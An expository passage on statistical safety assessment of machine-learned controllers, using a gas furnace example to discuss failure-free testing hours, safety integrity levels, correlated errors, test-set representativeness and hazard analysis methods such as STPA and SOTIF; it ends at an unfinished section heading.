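The owner of a furnace may care less about a bound on λ than about whether the controller will get through the next year. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculate this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability distribution for λ and updates it with the test results. They use a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and mean *a*/*b*, so *b* acts roughly like a number of hours already observed and *a* like a number of failures seen in them. A test of *t*₀ hours without failure changes *b* to *b* + *t*₀ and leaves *a* as it was. The probability of no failure in a further *t* hours is then

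((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*.

For an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini treat all values of λ as equally likely, which corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The formula then becomes *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which equals one half when *t* = *t*₀. However long a program has run without failure, it therefore has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

This is reassuring for a single furnace. After 300,000 failure-free hours in testing, the chance of a dangerous failure in the furnace's first year is about 3%. But if the manufacturer then sells 1,000 of the controllers, together they accumulate another 300,000 hours in 12.5 days, and the chance that at least one fails dangerously in that time is 50%.

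With the same starting belief, the probability that λ is below 10⁻⁵ after 300,000 failure-free hours is 95%, which matches the confidence from the zero-failure bound. The choice between classical and Bayesian statistics therefore matters little unless the assessor starts with a strong opinion. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of such an opinion, an assessor who sees only 1,000 failure-free hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours by starting with *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2. But that assessor already believed before the test that the program had a 46% chance of running a million hours without failure. The test raised that chance only to 50%, so the initial belief needs other grounds.

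### Finding and removing faults

Developers normally fix a program when it fails during testing, so it becomes more reliable. Reliability growth models estimate the current failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to test data from a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
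|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing each of them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

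Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as six faults were removed, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight at ten inputs per second, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. For a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, they would have to remove fifteen faults, and finding the last would take about four years on one machine, or two weeks on a hundred. Six data points are weak support for extrapolating that far, but the difference between the two targets is so large that the exact slope has little effect on the comparison.

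Both calculations assume that every correction works and breaks nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini consider this assumption unsafe even for ordinary programs, because there is no limit to the damage a bad correction can do, and they see no way to gain confidence in a correction except another long run without failure. The assumption is even less safe for a learned controller, because retraining can worsen its response to situations it used to handle well. Unless the developer has other evidence linking the new version to the old, the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero.

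### When the hours count for a learned controller

Frequent retraining alone can make the target unreachable. A hundred furnaces accumulate 219,000 hours in three months. If the manufacturer retrains the controller every quarter, no version completes the 300,000 hours required for 10⁻⁵, even if none of them fails. A controller that keeps learning in service has even less evidence behind it, because each copy has only its own recent history. The manufacturer has to freeze the network during the test and keep selling the frozen version afterwards.

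The formula also requires a constant failure rate. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) justifies this assumption mathematically. If a program contains many faults, and its surroundings trigger each one rarely and independently, the combined failures approach a Poisson process with a constant rate. A learned controller with many small regions of bad behaviour fits this description fairly well. However, the theorem holds only if the surroundings keep triggering faults at the same average rate.

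The failure rate was not constant for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the danger grew as they became more skilled. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without an accident before the first overdose. Even if the rate had been constant, that record would have shown only that it was below 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, at 95% confidence. Furnace operators who come to trust a learned controller may likewise begin to open the door more often or load the chamber differently, and the consequences would not appear in the first months of operation.

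The test also has to reflect the operational profile. Suppose the manufacturer tests the controller that mishandles an open door while one blower is down, using a hundred plants where that combination occurs once every fifty years per plant. If the controller has no other fault, it has an even chance of completing 300,000 hours in total without failing. At a plant where the combination occurs every two years, its failure rate is almost six times the rate that the successful test appeared to support.

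Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the new use must be identical to that in the record, not just similar. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode, in which they stop doing their normal job. A special combination of inputs switches it on. If that combination never occurs in the record but occasionally occurs at the new site, the program will fail there, even though the two input distributions differ at only one point. Even the developers may not know all the inputs that matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe another case, in which developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

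No owner can prove that two furnaces have identical input distributions, but the owner can get closer to this condition by recording the controller's inputs during the test and comparing them with those at the new plant, including fuel composition, loads, start-ups and the frequency of repairs. The controller's design also matters. Ladkin and Littlewood allow the simple formula for software whose response depends only on its current input, or on a sequence of inputs that begins from a known starting state. A network that uses the last ten minutes of sensor readings nearly qualifies, but one whose internal memory reaches back to the last start-up months ago does not, because each long run is in effect a single trial.

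Adding up hours from different furnaces measures their average failure rate, which can hide a much higher rate on one of them. Suppose the controller never fails dangerously on 99 furnaces but does so at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour on the hundredth, which has an unusual burner layout. The average rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the fleet has a 74% chance of completing 300,000 combined hours without a dangerous failure. The manufacturer's claim would be true of the fleet, but the rate on the hundredth furnace would be ten times the 10⁻⁵ on the certificate. Running many units for a short time also misses problems that take a long time to develop. Ten thousand furnaces reach 300,000 combined hours in 30 hours, which is too short to cover a winter or reveal a slowly drifting thermometer. A hundred furnaces on the same gas main also experience any change in the gas together, so they do not provide a hundred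 independent tests of how the controller handles that change.

The required test length also depends on the test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether an observed behaviour was a failure. If the oracle detects only a fraction *d* of dangerous failures, the test has to be 1/*d* times as long, so an oracle that misses half of them doubles the requirement to 600,000 hours. The trip system's log is a natural oracle for the furnace, because most dangerous controller failures should end in a trip. But it misses overheating on the side of the chamber away from the temperature sensor, failures that an operator corrects before the limit is reached, and gas that collects and disperses without igniting. To count these, the owner needs additional sensors during the test and a rule, written beforehand, for what counts as dangerous.

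In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle were increasingly limiting the claims that testing could support. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests on emulators possible, so the number of hours was less of a limit than before.

### Proven in use

A manufacturer can also base the argument on hours already accumulated. Standards call a product "proven in use" if its operating history can replace some of the usual evidence. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies this to existing software. The first edition, IEC (2000), allows a manufacturer to add up the hours from several sites if the software version is identical, the operational profile is similar and there is an effective system for reporting failures. It also suggests that software developed for SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 if its record is long enough.

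Published figures for the required hours differ. In their paper on artificial intelligence, Braband and Schäbe quote 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. These figures differ by a factor of 100, but the failure-rate limits for the two levels differ by a factor of 1,000. In 2015 they had quoted 300,000 hours for SIL 1. Most of the discrepancy comes from the original table.

| SIL | Hours in Annex D (2000), 95% confidence | Target these hours support | Hours to support the upper limit of the SIL |
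|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

Annex D uses the strict end of each band, so its hours for SIL 1 would support a rate at the boundary with SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end, which is all that the definition of a SIL requires. Braband and Schäbe's figure for SIL 1 comes from the strict end, but their figure for SIL 4, 3 × 10⁸ hours, matches the lenient end and is the figure Annex D gives for SIL 3. A claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires 300,000 failure-free hours, and a manufacturer who follows Annex D literally will collect ten times as many. The extra hours are a useful margin if the record is not quite representative, but they cannot make up for a plant with a different profile.

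Other standards have recommended far fewer hours. According to Schäbe and Braband, the 2003 railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment to show high confidence at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A million hours without failure supports a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 1 band. The standard also recommends a safety analysis and detailed documentation, which would have to provide nearly all the evidence for a SIL 3 or SIL 4 claim.

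For a learned controller, the requirement for an identical version is likely to be the first one that is hard to meet. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the standards as requiring the same program binary on the same processor, with a record of a year or more, and notes that this prevents developers from improving a learned component quickly through retraining or new chips. Schäbe and Braband are equally strict about ordinary software, which they usually treat as a different component once a fault has been corrected.

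Ladkin and Littlewood object that Annex D encourages manufacturers to "put in the numbers" without checking whether the mathematics applies. One of their examples is a client with 10⁸ logged hours for an operating system, several times what SIL 3 requires by their reckoning. They doubt that the client could ever show that the new use has the same distribution of inputs as the logged use. Annex D recommends its method particularly for operating systems, and Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, cites this recommendation as clear evidence that the annex needs revising. The third edition revises it. Genorma's catalogue entry for the new Part 7, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists new wording, explanations and examples on proven in use.

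### Operating records so far

Learned controllers in road vehicles have by far the longest records of any in a safety-critical role. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to the death rate on American roads, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 11 million hours, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. The human death rate at that speed is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so matching it amounts to meeting a SIL 2 target.

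Kalra and Paddock were thinking of test fleets, but commercial fleets now drive much more. By the end of September 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the same assumed speed, this is about 5 million hours, 17 times the requirement for 10⁻⁵. The distance is still less than half of what Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. Injuries are frequent enough to count directly. Waymo's data show fewer than one crash with a reported injury per million miles, or less than 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is not a dangerous failure rate, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, so the rate does not apply to any single version.

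Learned plant controllers have nothing comparable. In early 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. If there was no dangerous failure in those 840 hours, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour at 95% confidence, about 360 times too high to claim 10⁻⁵. The plant kept the controller, and a full year without a dangerous failure would lower the bound to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. To reach 10⁻⁵ in a year, Yokogawa would need the same unchanged controller to run without a dangerous failure at 35 sufficiently similar plants.

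## From errors per decision to dangerous failures per hour

Developers of neural networks usually measure errors per input, for example the share of test images that a network gets wrong. A safety target is a rate per hour. If the furnace controller sets the valves ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were a dangerous failure, a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow

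10⁻⁵ ÷ 36,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

errors per decision, or one in 3.6 billion. To show this with 95% confidence, the controller would have to make about 11 billion decisions without an error, which takes the same 300,000 hours as before. But most wrong decisions do no harm, so the true allowance is larger. How much larger depends on the furnace as well as the network.

### Which errors are dangerous

A wrong valve setting causes a hazard only if it lasts long enough to affect the furnace and the furnace is vulnerable at the time. Suppose a wrong setting lasting a tenth of a second has almost no effect, because the valves move slowly. Three seconds of too much air, however, can blow out the flames with the burners at their lowest setting (low fire), and unburnt gas then enters the chamber. The table converts an error rate into a dangerous failure rate, using invented numbers.

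| Step | Assumed value | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10 per second | 36,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 |
| Wrong decisions that begin a run of at least three seconds | 1 in 1,000 errors | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Such runs that occur at low fire | 1 in 100 runs | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The controller's error rate is 360,000 times the 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ calculated above, yet its dangerous failure rate is only 3.6 times the target. Thirty wrong decisions in a row blow out the flames only once, so the third step counts runs of errors instead of single errors.

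Each factor has to be measured under the conditions that the earlier steps have already selected. The last step therefore needs the share of long runs that occur at low fire, which is easy to confuse with the share of time the burners spend there. Even if the burners are at low fire for only 1% of the time, the controller probably makes more errors in that state if the training records contain few hours of it. If a tenth of the long runs occur at low fire, the dangerous failure rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

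The size of an error is also an unreliable guide to its danger. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examines a network that locates an aircraft on a runway from camera images so that a controller can steer it. In some positions the network's error exceeded the threshold for a failure, but the aircraft still taxied safely. Conversely, a furnace controller that always supplies slightly too much fuel may eventually overheat the chamber, even though it makes no large errors.

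*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates a network's error rate, the total probability under the operational profile of all inputs it gets wrong, with its probability of failure on demand (PFD). This works in the special case where each input is a separate demand and each wrong output is a failure, as in a system that inspects one image and then either stops a machine or does not. A controller that acts continuously meets neither condition.

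For such a controller, engineers can calculate how errors affect the whole system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) summarises a vision network by its confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes one state for another. A program combines this table with a model of the rest of the system to compute the probability of a system failure, with a confidence interval. If the interval is too wide, the table shows where to collect more data. However, the table contains only frequencies, so it cannot show whether errors occur singly or in long runs.

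### Testing only the dangerous situations

Engineers can avoid much of this conversion if they know when the controller could be dangerous. Suppose that the only dangerous moment is when an operator opens the furnace door at low fire, and that this happens once in 100 hours. The dangerous failure rate is then

0.01 per hour × probability of failure per door opening.

A target of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows one failure in 1,000 openings. As with failure-free hours, about 3,000 representative openings without a failure support that limit at 95% confidence. If each opening takes ten minutes to stage, the test takes 500 hours.

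In normal operation, 3,000 such openings would take 300,000 hours. The shortcut therefore requires as many dangerous moments as the long test and saves time only by skipping the uneventful hours between them. It is valid if those hours are safe, and if the engineers know how often the situation arises and can reproduce it accurately.

The frequency is an estimate. If the owner found ten such openings in 1,000 hours of records, the true frequency could be as high as 0.017 per hour, at 95% confidence. The 3,000 trials would then support an upper limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the owner would need about 5,100 trials to meet the original target. Even then, the confidence that both estimates hold is guaranteed only to be at least 90%, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong. The new controller can also change the frequency. If it saves gas by keeping the burners at low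 fire for longer, more door openings will be dangerous than in the old records.

Like test hours, the trials must match the operational profile. If there are ten equally common kinds of opening and the engineers stage 300 of each, the trials support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for this mixture, but only one in 100 for any single kind. A plant where every opening is of the worst kind could therefore have a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

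Finally, the engineers may have overlooked some situations altogether. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) accounts for this by treating every case outside the tested scope as a failure. If *p* is the bound on the failure probability within the scope and *q* is the probability of being outside it, the total is at most

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*.

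If one door opening in 1,000 is of a kind the tests did not cover, *q* uses up the entire allowance, however well the controller performed in the trials.

### A sensor standard applied to learned distance measurement

An IEC specification for sensors that protect people, TS 62998-1 (2019), uses the same relationship between rates and demands. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* applies it to a learned component that measures the distance to an object. If *L* is the highest permitted dangerous failure rate and *D* is the number of demands per hour, the probability *P* of an acceptable reading must satisfy

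*P* > 1 − *L*/*D*.

For the furnace door, *L* = 10⁻⁵ and *D* = 0.01 give *P* > 0.999, as before. The specification also defines six performance classes with fixed values. For SIL 3 the component needs class E, which allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ unacceptable readings per demand. A component that just meets class E reaches the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour at four demands an hour. On a machine with forty demands an hour, its rate would be ten times the limit.

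A direct test of class E would require 120 million independent readings without a failure. The worked example avoids this test by assuming that the readings follow a normal distribution. The acceptable range must then extend about 5.6 standard deviations on either side of the true distance. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the machine needs a margin of 11 cm.

As with Braband and Schäbe's flame detector, a sample of ordinary size cannot confirm that the distribution is normal so far from the mean. A learned component can also make a different kind of error, such as measuring the distance to a wall instead of the person in front of it. The standard deviation of ordinary readings does not show how often that happens. *Safety design concepts* rates the method as one of the cheapest of the five it compares but adds that engineers have little experience with it and that each industry needs to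 discuss whether it applies to machine learning.

### Why errors come in runs

A tenth of a second after a wrong decision, the furnace has hardly changed, so the controller receives almost the same readings and will often repeat the mistake. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, distinguishes two cases. An error may be isolated, so that changing a single pixel of the input image would correct it. Or the network may be operating in a region where it had little training data or where the task is harder, in which case the next output is also likely to be wrong.

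Filtering helps with isolated errors. A designer might let the controller act only when five decisions in a row agree. If the controller is wrong once in 100 decisions and the errors are independent, the probability of five consecutive errors is 10⁻¹⁰. But if an error persists for all five decisions, the filter lets it through. A longer filter blocks a persistent error only if it requires more decisions than the run of errors contains, and it delays the response to real changes in the furnace.

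*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports how long errors persist in a landing system that Daedalean developed and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. One network finds the runway in camera images and another estimates its position. The second network's errors had a correlation time of about three seconds, which is roughly how far apart two errors must be to count as unrelated. At six images a second, eighteen consecutive images therefore provide about as much information on the error rate as one independent image.

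A calculation in the same report shows how much depends on this. The runway-tracking software stops tracking after the first network has missed the runway in a set number of consecutive images. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the network misses the runway in 10% of images, independently each time. The probability of losing the runway over five minutes is then 0.016 if the limit is five misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it is ten, or 0.19 and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ losses per hour of tracking. Raising the limit by five images, which take less than a second, appears to reduce the loss rate by a factor of 100,000.

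Suppose the network still misses 10% of images, but a miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The correlation time is then 1.3 seconds, less than half of what Balduzzi and colleagues measured for the other network. Five minutes would contain nearly five runs of ten or more misses on average, so the system would almost certainly lose the runway, even though its error rate per image is unchanged. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their calculation as an illustration and say a complete assessment would have to include the correlations.

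Their data also contain errors that no filter of this kind would remove. On one runway, the position estimates were consistently off, probably because there was too little training data, and Balduzzi and colleagues excluded that runway from their error analysis. In the flight tests, the false detections were real objects that looked like runways, such as stretches of road, rather than random spots that happened to line up. Cima and colleagues recommend checking the average error separately in different parts of the operating range, because a good overall average can hide a weak region. The furnace would need separate error rates for cold starts, low fire and open doors, and a record of how long each error lasted.

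### An aircraft warning system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the whole conversion in the other direction, from a safety target to an error rate per image, for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The target is modest because the pilots are also watching for signs. The learned component is allowed to miss a sign in 4 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. With an average flight of four hours, this is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the highest rate SIL 1 permits. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so the allowed miss rate per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

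As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines twelve images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

∑ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. This equals the allowance when *p* is 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires the network to miss at most 10% of images, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. An error rate that would be unremarkable in an image benchmark thus appears sufficient for a safety function.

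Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers can assume independence when setting a requirement, as long as they do not rely on that assumption to verify the finished system. Pai reasons that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong, so a network that meets the requirement will also meet the safety target.

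The system can exceed the allowance even when the network's error rate is below 12.4%, the rate at which the formula reaches the allowance. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all twelve images, and that the network misses 10% of images of the other signs. Its overall error rate is only 10.09%, but the system fails on at least one sign in 1,000, five times the allowance. In the extreme case, where the network always gets all twelve images of a sign right or all twelve wrong, a 10% error rate means that the system fails on one sign in ten.

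The test therefore has to use whole approaches instead of single images. Pai calculates that measuring the error rate per image closely enough requires 26,393 independent images at 99.9% confidence. Twelve images of the same sign are not independent, so the engineers might need almost as many approaches as images. At the same confidence, about 34,500 representative approaches without a failure would demonstrate the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly. That is only 31% more than the number of images, and it requires no assumption about how errors within an approach are related. At 95% confidence, 15,000 would be enough.

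### Obstacle detection for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets a much stricter target for a driverless freight train that uses cameras to look for obstacles on the track. It limits missed obstacles to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper end of SIL 3, and assumes that an obstacle, or a period of poor images, occurs twice in 24 hours.

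They do not expect current image recognition to miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and use 4% in their example. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles, which gives

2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

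(The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.) This is more than a thousand times the limit. The complete system therefore has three modules and brakes the train if they disagree. It misses an obstacle only if all three modules do:

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is almost 300 times better than required, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could already be certified for low-speed freight trains.

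Their calculation treats each obstacle as a single decision and does not rely on later images to correct an error in the first, so it is more cautious in that respect than the aircraft calculations. But it assumes that six channels, all using cameras, fail independently. At two obstacles a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system to miss one obstacle in about 830,000. If slightly more than that share of obstacles were invisible to all six channels, as a grey tarpaulin might be at dusk, the train would exceed the limit even if the channels made no other errors.

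Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test could detect channels that work similarly, but it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Two channels might examine different parts of the tarpaulin and both miss it. To demonstrate the required rate of joint failures directly, the developers would need to test the channels on about 2.5 million representative obstacles without a joint miss, which is equivalent to the 30 million hours of the zero-failure bound.

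### Whether a test set can represent real use

Each of these calculations relies on test cases that represent the real ones. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that image test sets seldom do. Developers usually choose some categories, then collect pictures for each from the internet or take their own. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and it does not give every possible image a known chance of selection. Goldman and Tsotsos cite experiments in which classifiers did much worse on new test sets, even when researchers had built them the same way as the originals.

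Their mathematical argument uses a formula from survey statistics. Let *N* be the number of possible images, *n* the number tested, σ² the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image, and ρ the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network gets it right. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy is

E[ρ²] × (*N* − 1)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) × σ².

In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and the error shrinks as *n* grows. If the sample is not random, developers cannot determine ρ from the test set alone. If ρ could take any possible value, the upper bound on the error is about σ² however many images they test, which makes the bound useless. In one example, ρ² is 0.01 and the test set contains half of all possible images, yet the measured accuracy may be off by five percentage points, as it may be with a random sample of 100 images.

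The figure of five points does not apply to a safety-related controller, because Goldman and Tsotsos set σ² to 1/4, the largest possible value, which applies to a network that is wrong half the time. If a network fails on one image in 1,000, a test set with half of all images would show at most two failures in 1,000, which would happen if it contained all of them. But the part of the argument that matters for safety still holds. The test set could also contain none of the failures, and the developers would then see a perfect result and be unable to tell from the data that it was misleading.

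If the test cases are a random sample, the size of *N* matters much less than the title suggests. Then 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability below one in 1,000, whether there are a million possible cases or 10⁴⁰⁰. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples are sometimes available. A hospital can collect all its X-ray images from a year, and these represent next year's images if little changes. To apply the result to other hospitals, one must also assume that their images are similar.

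A furnace's control system can record every sensor reading, so the owner can draw moments at random from a year of operation and test the learned controller on them. This answers the sampling objection for single decisions at that plant, but the records only cover operation under the old program. Once the learned controller sets the valves, its decisions influence which temperatures and pressures occur next, and it may bring the furnace into states that the old program never did. Sampling those states requires running the furnace with the new controller or using a good model of the furnace.

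The objection is stronger for the 3,000 staged door openings, because engineers choose the conditions. Suppose that 2% of real openings involve a combination of load and draught that nobody thought to stage, and that the controller fails in one in twenty of these. Those failures would amount to one in 1,000 real openings, which is the entire allowance, yet all 3,000 trials would succeed. The engineers can reduce this risk by picking real openings at random from the plant's records and reproducing the conditions of each. The trials will still omit any conditions that the sensors didn't measure, which could include draughts.

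## Failure modes that nobody has listed

An engineer can bound a controller's total dangerous failure rate without knowing how it fails. A run of 300,000 failure-free hours supports a bound of 10⁻⁵ per hour whether the controller has one hidden failure mode or a thousand. But the total rate is not enough to judge whether the trip system would respond to the next failure, or whether a failure at one plant is likely to recur at another. The engineer also has to know the failure mode and its trigger, which is why IEC 61508 requires a list of the foreseeable modes.

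Suppose the furnace controller fails dangerously at exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour and the trip system has a PFD of 0.02. If the trip sensors can detect every such failure, a hazard gets past the trip system about once in 570 years. If they cannot detect one failure in ten, such as overheating on the far side of the chamber, the hazard rate is

10⁻⁵ × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or once in 97 years. The controller's own failure rate is the same in both cases, so no amount of failure counting would reveal the difference.

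### Listing failures by component

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system can fail and trace the consequences. For the furnace, they would list a thermometer that reads low, a valve that sticks and a processor that stops. For the learned controller, they would list "wrong output", which is too vague to help the designer of the trip system.

Breaking the network into smaller parts does not help, because a network trained by trial and error has no separate modules to examine. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a conventional control system, which has modules for perception, path planning and motor control, each with its own objective. FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which every part works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) attributes this to properties that emerge only when components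 interact. For example, the new controller might hold the temperature so steadily that operators start opening the door at low fire, which they never dared to do before.

### Listing failures by command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, examines the commands a controller can give. Engineers first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways a command can be unsafe and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brakes might not engage on landing, engage during take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Engineers can make a similar list for the furnace.

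| How the command is unsafe | Fuel | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Fuel stops, the flame dies, and fuel then returns | No air while fuel flows |
| Given when it is dangerous | Fuel flows to a burner that is out | Strong air at low fire blows out the flames |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Fuel flows long before the igniter sparks | Air drops before fuel when the load falls |
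| Too long or too short | Full fuel continues above the temperature limit | The air flush before ignition ends while old gas remains |

The table stays this short however complicated the network is, because its size depends on the number of commands, not on what might cause a bad one. It therefore covers failures whose cause nobody has imagined. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. An engineer would probably not have listed yellow clothing as a cause of failure, but any list of unsafe commands would include failing to brake for a person in the vehicle's path. A runtime monitor can act on an unsafe command whatever caused it.

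The number of contexts stays finite only if engineers describe them by the state of the furnace, such as "this burner is out", instead of by the events that led to it. Measuring that state requires a flame detector at every burner. The list is also only as complete as the list of hazards it started from. If nobody thought of carbon monoxide leaking into the hall, no command in the table will be marked as causing it.

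In STPA's next step, analysts ask why a controller might give an unsafe command, and the list of possible reasons is again open-ended. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for this step. It is more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but it has more rules and takes longer to teach. For a neural network, Senczyszyn and colleagues replace much of the reasoning with experiments. They divide a delivery drone's flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and propose testing the network in each phase under sensor noise, delays, a partly blocked view, sluggish motors, fog and winds of up to 40 miles per hour.

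Senczyszyn and colleagues name eight kinds of disturbance. A grid with ten levels of each would have 100 million combinations, so they sample the critical regions more heavily. The search can find unpredicted causes of failure, but only among the disturbances they chose to vary. The share of failures on such a grid is not a failure rate, because the grid does not follow the operational profile. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method cannot provide formal guarantees.

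### Listing failures by situation

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function as built is not good enough for the situation. This field is called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them, and it explicitly includes those that are both unknown and unsafe. Developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness, and try to remove each weakness they find.

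A list of triggering conditions suits a learned controller better than a list of broken parts, because each of the controller's systematic failures has a trigger. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks for Automated Driving System Safety* (2023) reports five groups of triggering conditions for vehicles: the environment, the road and its surroundings, communication and interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. For a furnace, the triggers would be draughts, gas composition, loads, repairs and operators' habits. Engineers can use the groups to decide where to look, but each group can contain any number of conditions. The study also found the conditions hard to quantify, because they depend on one another and developers need new kinds of statistics.

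Data can reveal some triggering conditions that experts missed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts with a model that safety experts built and adds a triggering condition when observations differ from the model by more than chance would explain. This method can find only conditions whose effects already appear in the data. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many rare triggering conditions, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

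### Estimating the rate from unseen modes

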